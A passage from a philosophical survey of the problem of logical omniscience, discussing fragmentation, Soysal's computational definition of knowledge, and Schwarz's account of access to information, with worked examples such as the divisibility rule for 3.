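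In their decision theory, Elga and Rayo use access tables to explain why thinking can be worthwhile. In one example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb in a few seconds unless Watson solves a hard logic problem, and a note with the answer is within easy reach. Looking at the note is clearly sensible, but standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so it implies that he would gain nothing by looking.

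Elga and Rayo instead give Watson a separate set of degrees of confidence for each situation. In each situation, he has the logical information about the sentences he is attending to, and thinking changes which sentences he attends to. Later Moriarty offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot tell at first. He examines its parts a few at a time, learning how "and", "or" and "not" work in each, until he gives the whole sentence a probability of zero and declines the bet. The theory also treats choosing what to think about next as a decision that can be more or less rational.

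### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang accept both parts of Stalnaker's account for the sake of argument, and object that omniscience returns inside each fragment. Suppose that, in one fragment, the dispatcher knows that the six stored sentences express truths, and also knows this about modus ponens:

If "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" both express truths, so does "*q*".

In every world the fragment leaves possible, "A" and "A → B" express truths and the general rule holds, so "B" also expresses a truth. The same reasoning applies to "C" and to "D or E". If the dispatcher also knows the corresponding rule for reasoning by cases, "F" expresses a truth in all these worlds. The argument works for any number of steps, so the dispatcher knows every conclusion the rules yield.

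A defender can reply that no single fragment contains all the premises and rules. But people with minds that finely divided might miss even the simplest inference, and the theory could then no longer explain why they are usually competent. Another reply is that someone can know a general rule without recognizing a particular case of it. This happens with long formulas whose structure is hard to see, but Bjerring and Tang assume that the agent understands the sentences involved.

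Elga and Rayo could say that the agent is not yet attending to the sentence that states the next conclusion. This explanation works better for some conclusions than for others. If someone is attending to *p*, to *q*, to "*p* and *q*" and to the rule for joining sentences with "and", it is hard to see why they could not reach "*q*, and *p* and *q*".

Soysal makes a similar objection using the example of Ola, who writes down all the axioms and rules of a system and says she is looking for a proof of a certain theorem. She has only one task, and everything she needs is in front of her. Trying to prove the theorem does not make her stop knowing the axioms, just as playing chess does not make people stop knowing the rules. Insisting that she must be fragmented is ad hoc. In an early blog post, *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, Schwarz adds that if every calculation united two fragments, nearly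 every mathematical belief would need its own fragment.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* finds the same fault in Lewis's example. The fragment in which the street runs east-west and the railway is parallel to it implies that the railway does not run north-south. If fragments guide action, there must be some situation in which Lewis would act on this, but there may be none. If he were standing on the railway and wanted to see the rest of it, he might set off north or south.

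These objections leave fragmentation plausible for Jack, who clearly has the information in one situation and lacks access to it in another. They show that fragmentation cannot explain every failure to draw a conclusion, and Stalnaker does not claim that it can. He describes a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they carry the information about whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot use it without a third component that connects them. Each component also carries the information about whether its own number is prime, and the machine cannot use that either. Here the machine lacks a way to compute the answer, and there is no separate information to combine.

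### Soysal's repair

Soysal keeps the metalinguistic account and replaces fragmentation with computation. The starting point is the algorithmic definition of knowledge, on which an agent knows a sentence if its algorithm answers "Yes". Soysal finds this too narrow, because people use knowledge for more than answering questions, and even then they give the right answer only if they want to. On Soysal's definition, an agent knows P if and only if:

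- it is in a state that carries the information that P;
- it has an algorithm that, for tasks related to P and within a limit on resources, reliably produces behaviour that would satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

The restriction to related tasks blocks closure. Soysal also argues for this restriction on independent grounds. Stalnaker's condition about action gives the same role to the belief that there is dessert in the fridge and the belief that someone was elected President, but only the first explains why someone opens the fridge.

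Information is still closed under consequence, so if Ola knows the axioms and rules, her state carries the information that every theorem expresses the necessary truth. Her knowledge is not closed in this way, because she may be able to list the axioms and use them in simple proofs without being able to settle a hard theorem in a reasonable time.

The definition has an odd result for conjunctions. Let X be the proposition that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, and let Y be some theorem that follows. "X and Y" is true in the same worlds as X, so on this theory of content they are the same proposition. If Ola knows X, she therefore knows "X and Y", even though she does not know Y. Soysal replies that it would still be wrong to say "Ola knows the basics and the theorem", because this conveys that she can also handle tasks about the theorem. This is a reasonable account of how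 people talk. But Soysal defers the question of which tasks go with which propositions outside mathematics, and without an answer the definition makes few predictions.

The repair also gives up part of the view it was meant to save, because full consequence now describes the information an agent carries, and knowing something takes more than that. Like the algorithmic models, Soysal's definition also counts an agent as knowing an answer it has not yet computed, if the agent could compute it within the limit.

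### Schwarz on access

Schwarz argued in 2026 that many discussions of the problem ignore how agents store and retrieve information. We observe people saying they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, complaining about getting the wrong change when they have miscounted it, or making stupid moves at chess. To say that they lack full confidence in necessary truths goes beyond these observations, because "confidence" here is a theoretical term. Some of these cases resemble the Fahrenheit example, but in the hard cases the person seems to have all the relevant facts already.

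In one of these cases, Schwarz makes a chess move that allows the opponent to force checkmate in two moves. Someone could explain that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, that only two replies are then possible, and that each allows checkmate. But Schwarz already knew each of these facts.

The other case is about why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained this to a ten-year-old daughter, beginning with a two-digit number whose digits are *a* and *b*:

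1. The number is 10*a* + *b*.
2. 10*a* is 9*a* + *a*, so the number is 9*a* + (*a* + *b*).
3. 9*a* is always divisible by 3.
4. Dividing the number by 3 therefore leaves the same remainder as dividing *a* + *b* by 3.

For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and since 45 and 12 are both divisible by 3, so is 57. Schwarz says the explanation gave the daughter no new information, even about words, and that at no point could she have said "oh, I didn't know that". It only made explicit what she had known all along.

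Schwarz concludes that people in these cases fail to access information they have, because they haven't converted it into a form they can act on. Models with impossible worlds describe this failure badly. They imply that the chess player gave some probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, such as one where the bishop could not move to the square or the move was no threat, but the player never believed anything of the kind. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* raises a related difficulty. In an impossible world where Nassau Street and the railway are parallel, but one runs east-west and the other north-south, nothing determines whether someone who turns at right angles to the street will reach the railway. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a belief to guide action well in such a world.

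Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising but too crude. People can typically put two or three facts together and act on the result, but not seven or eight. Existing fragmentation models do not account for this limit, because they make all the consequences of the facts in a fragment available, however many facts there are. Information may also be out of reach because the relevant part of memory is poorly indexed, or because the information is too hard to convert from one format to another. Given so many possible causes, Schwarz understandably doubts that a simple general model of access exists.

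The idea that an agent knows the consequences but fails to reach them is more promising for particular systems. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine that has a fixed time to transform one formula into another. It may have time to transform a first formula into a second, and the second into a third, but not the first into the third. All its information is in one place, and the limit comes from its speed. A similar explanation for people would need evidence about how human memory and reasoning work, including how much effort each inference takes. Counting steps and measuring the effort of each inference would then be useful again, but as ways to model access to knowledge rather than knowledge itself.

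The two examples are better evidence that the person knew the premises than that they knew the conclusion. Schwarz's daughter could not have said "I didn't know that" about any step, but she could surely have said it about the rule that the steps explain. Elga and Rayo apply a similar test to "dreamt". If told that it is an English word ending in "mt", most people would think "I knew that already". The test supports earlier knowledge when a person merely failed to recall something, but seems to be evidence against it when they had to derive the answer. Schwarz claims only that there is *a sense* in which the person knew the conclusion, and also describes the chess player as not knowing that the move allowed a checkmate.

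### Already known or only knowable?

Much of the disagreement between this position and the knowability reading is about the word "know". Both sides can agree that, before the third dispatcher derives F, the stored facts settle it, the dispatcher cannot yet act on it, and thinking would help. On this position the dispatcher knows F but has not reached it, while on the knowability reading the dispatcher could know F but does not. Soysal's version is even closer to the knowability reading, because it separates the information an agent carries from what the agent knows.

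The same is true of M, "T, and I do not know T", which was a counterexample to the claim that people could know every consequence of what they know. If an agent already knows every consequence, it already knows T, so M is false and no longer a counterexample. But the limit on reasoning remains, now described as a limit on use, as the sentence "T, and I cannot yet use T" shows. The agent's state carries the information that this sentence is true, yet the agent could never come to use all of it, because being able to use T would make the second half false.

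The positions differ in substance about conclusions that no reasoning could reach, such as second-order consequences that an agent's proof system cannot prove. On the knowability reading, the agent must be able to reason from the premises to a conclusion, so these consequences do not count as knowable for it. If contents are sets of possible worlds, however, anyone who believes the premises already believes these conclusions, because they are true in every world where the premises are true. It is hard to see what it means to have this information "all along" if no amount of thinking would make it usable.

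The two readings also differ about reasoning that destroys knowledge, as when Mary considers her accountant's mistaken report and begins to doubt her own tax return. On the knowability reading, she could not come to know that the report is wrong. If her knowledge is closed under consequence, she already knows this but loses the knowledge as soon as she tries to use it. Talk of access suggests that the information stays the same until the person reaches it, but Mary's attempt to reach it destroys her knowledge.

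The access view explains failures of memory better than the knowability reading does. Jack has already stored the information about who lives in 23-H, so he needs no further premise or rule of inference to answer. The knowability reading only describes what follows from his stored information, so it cannot explain why he is unable to. On the access view, Jack and the chess player have the same kind of problem, because each has the right information in a form that does not suit the task. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether forgetting a name and overlooking a checkmate have similar causes, which is a question for psychologists.
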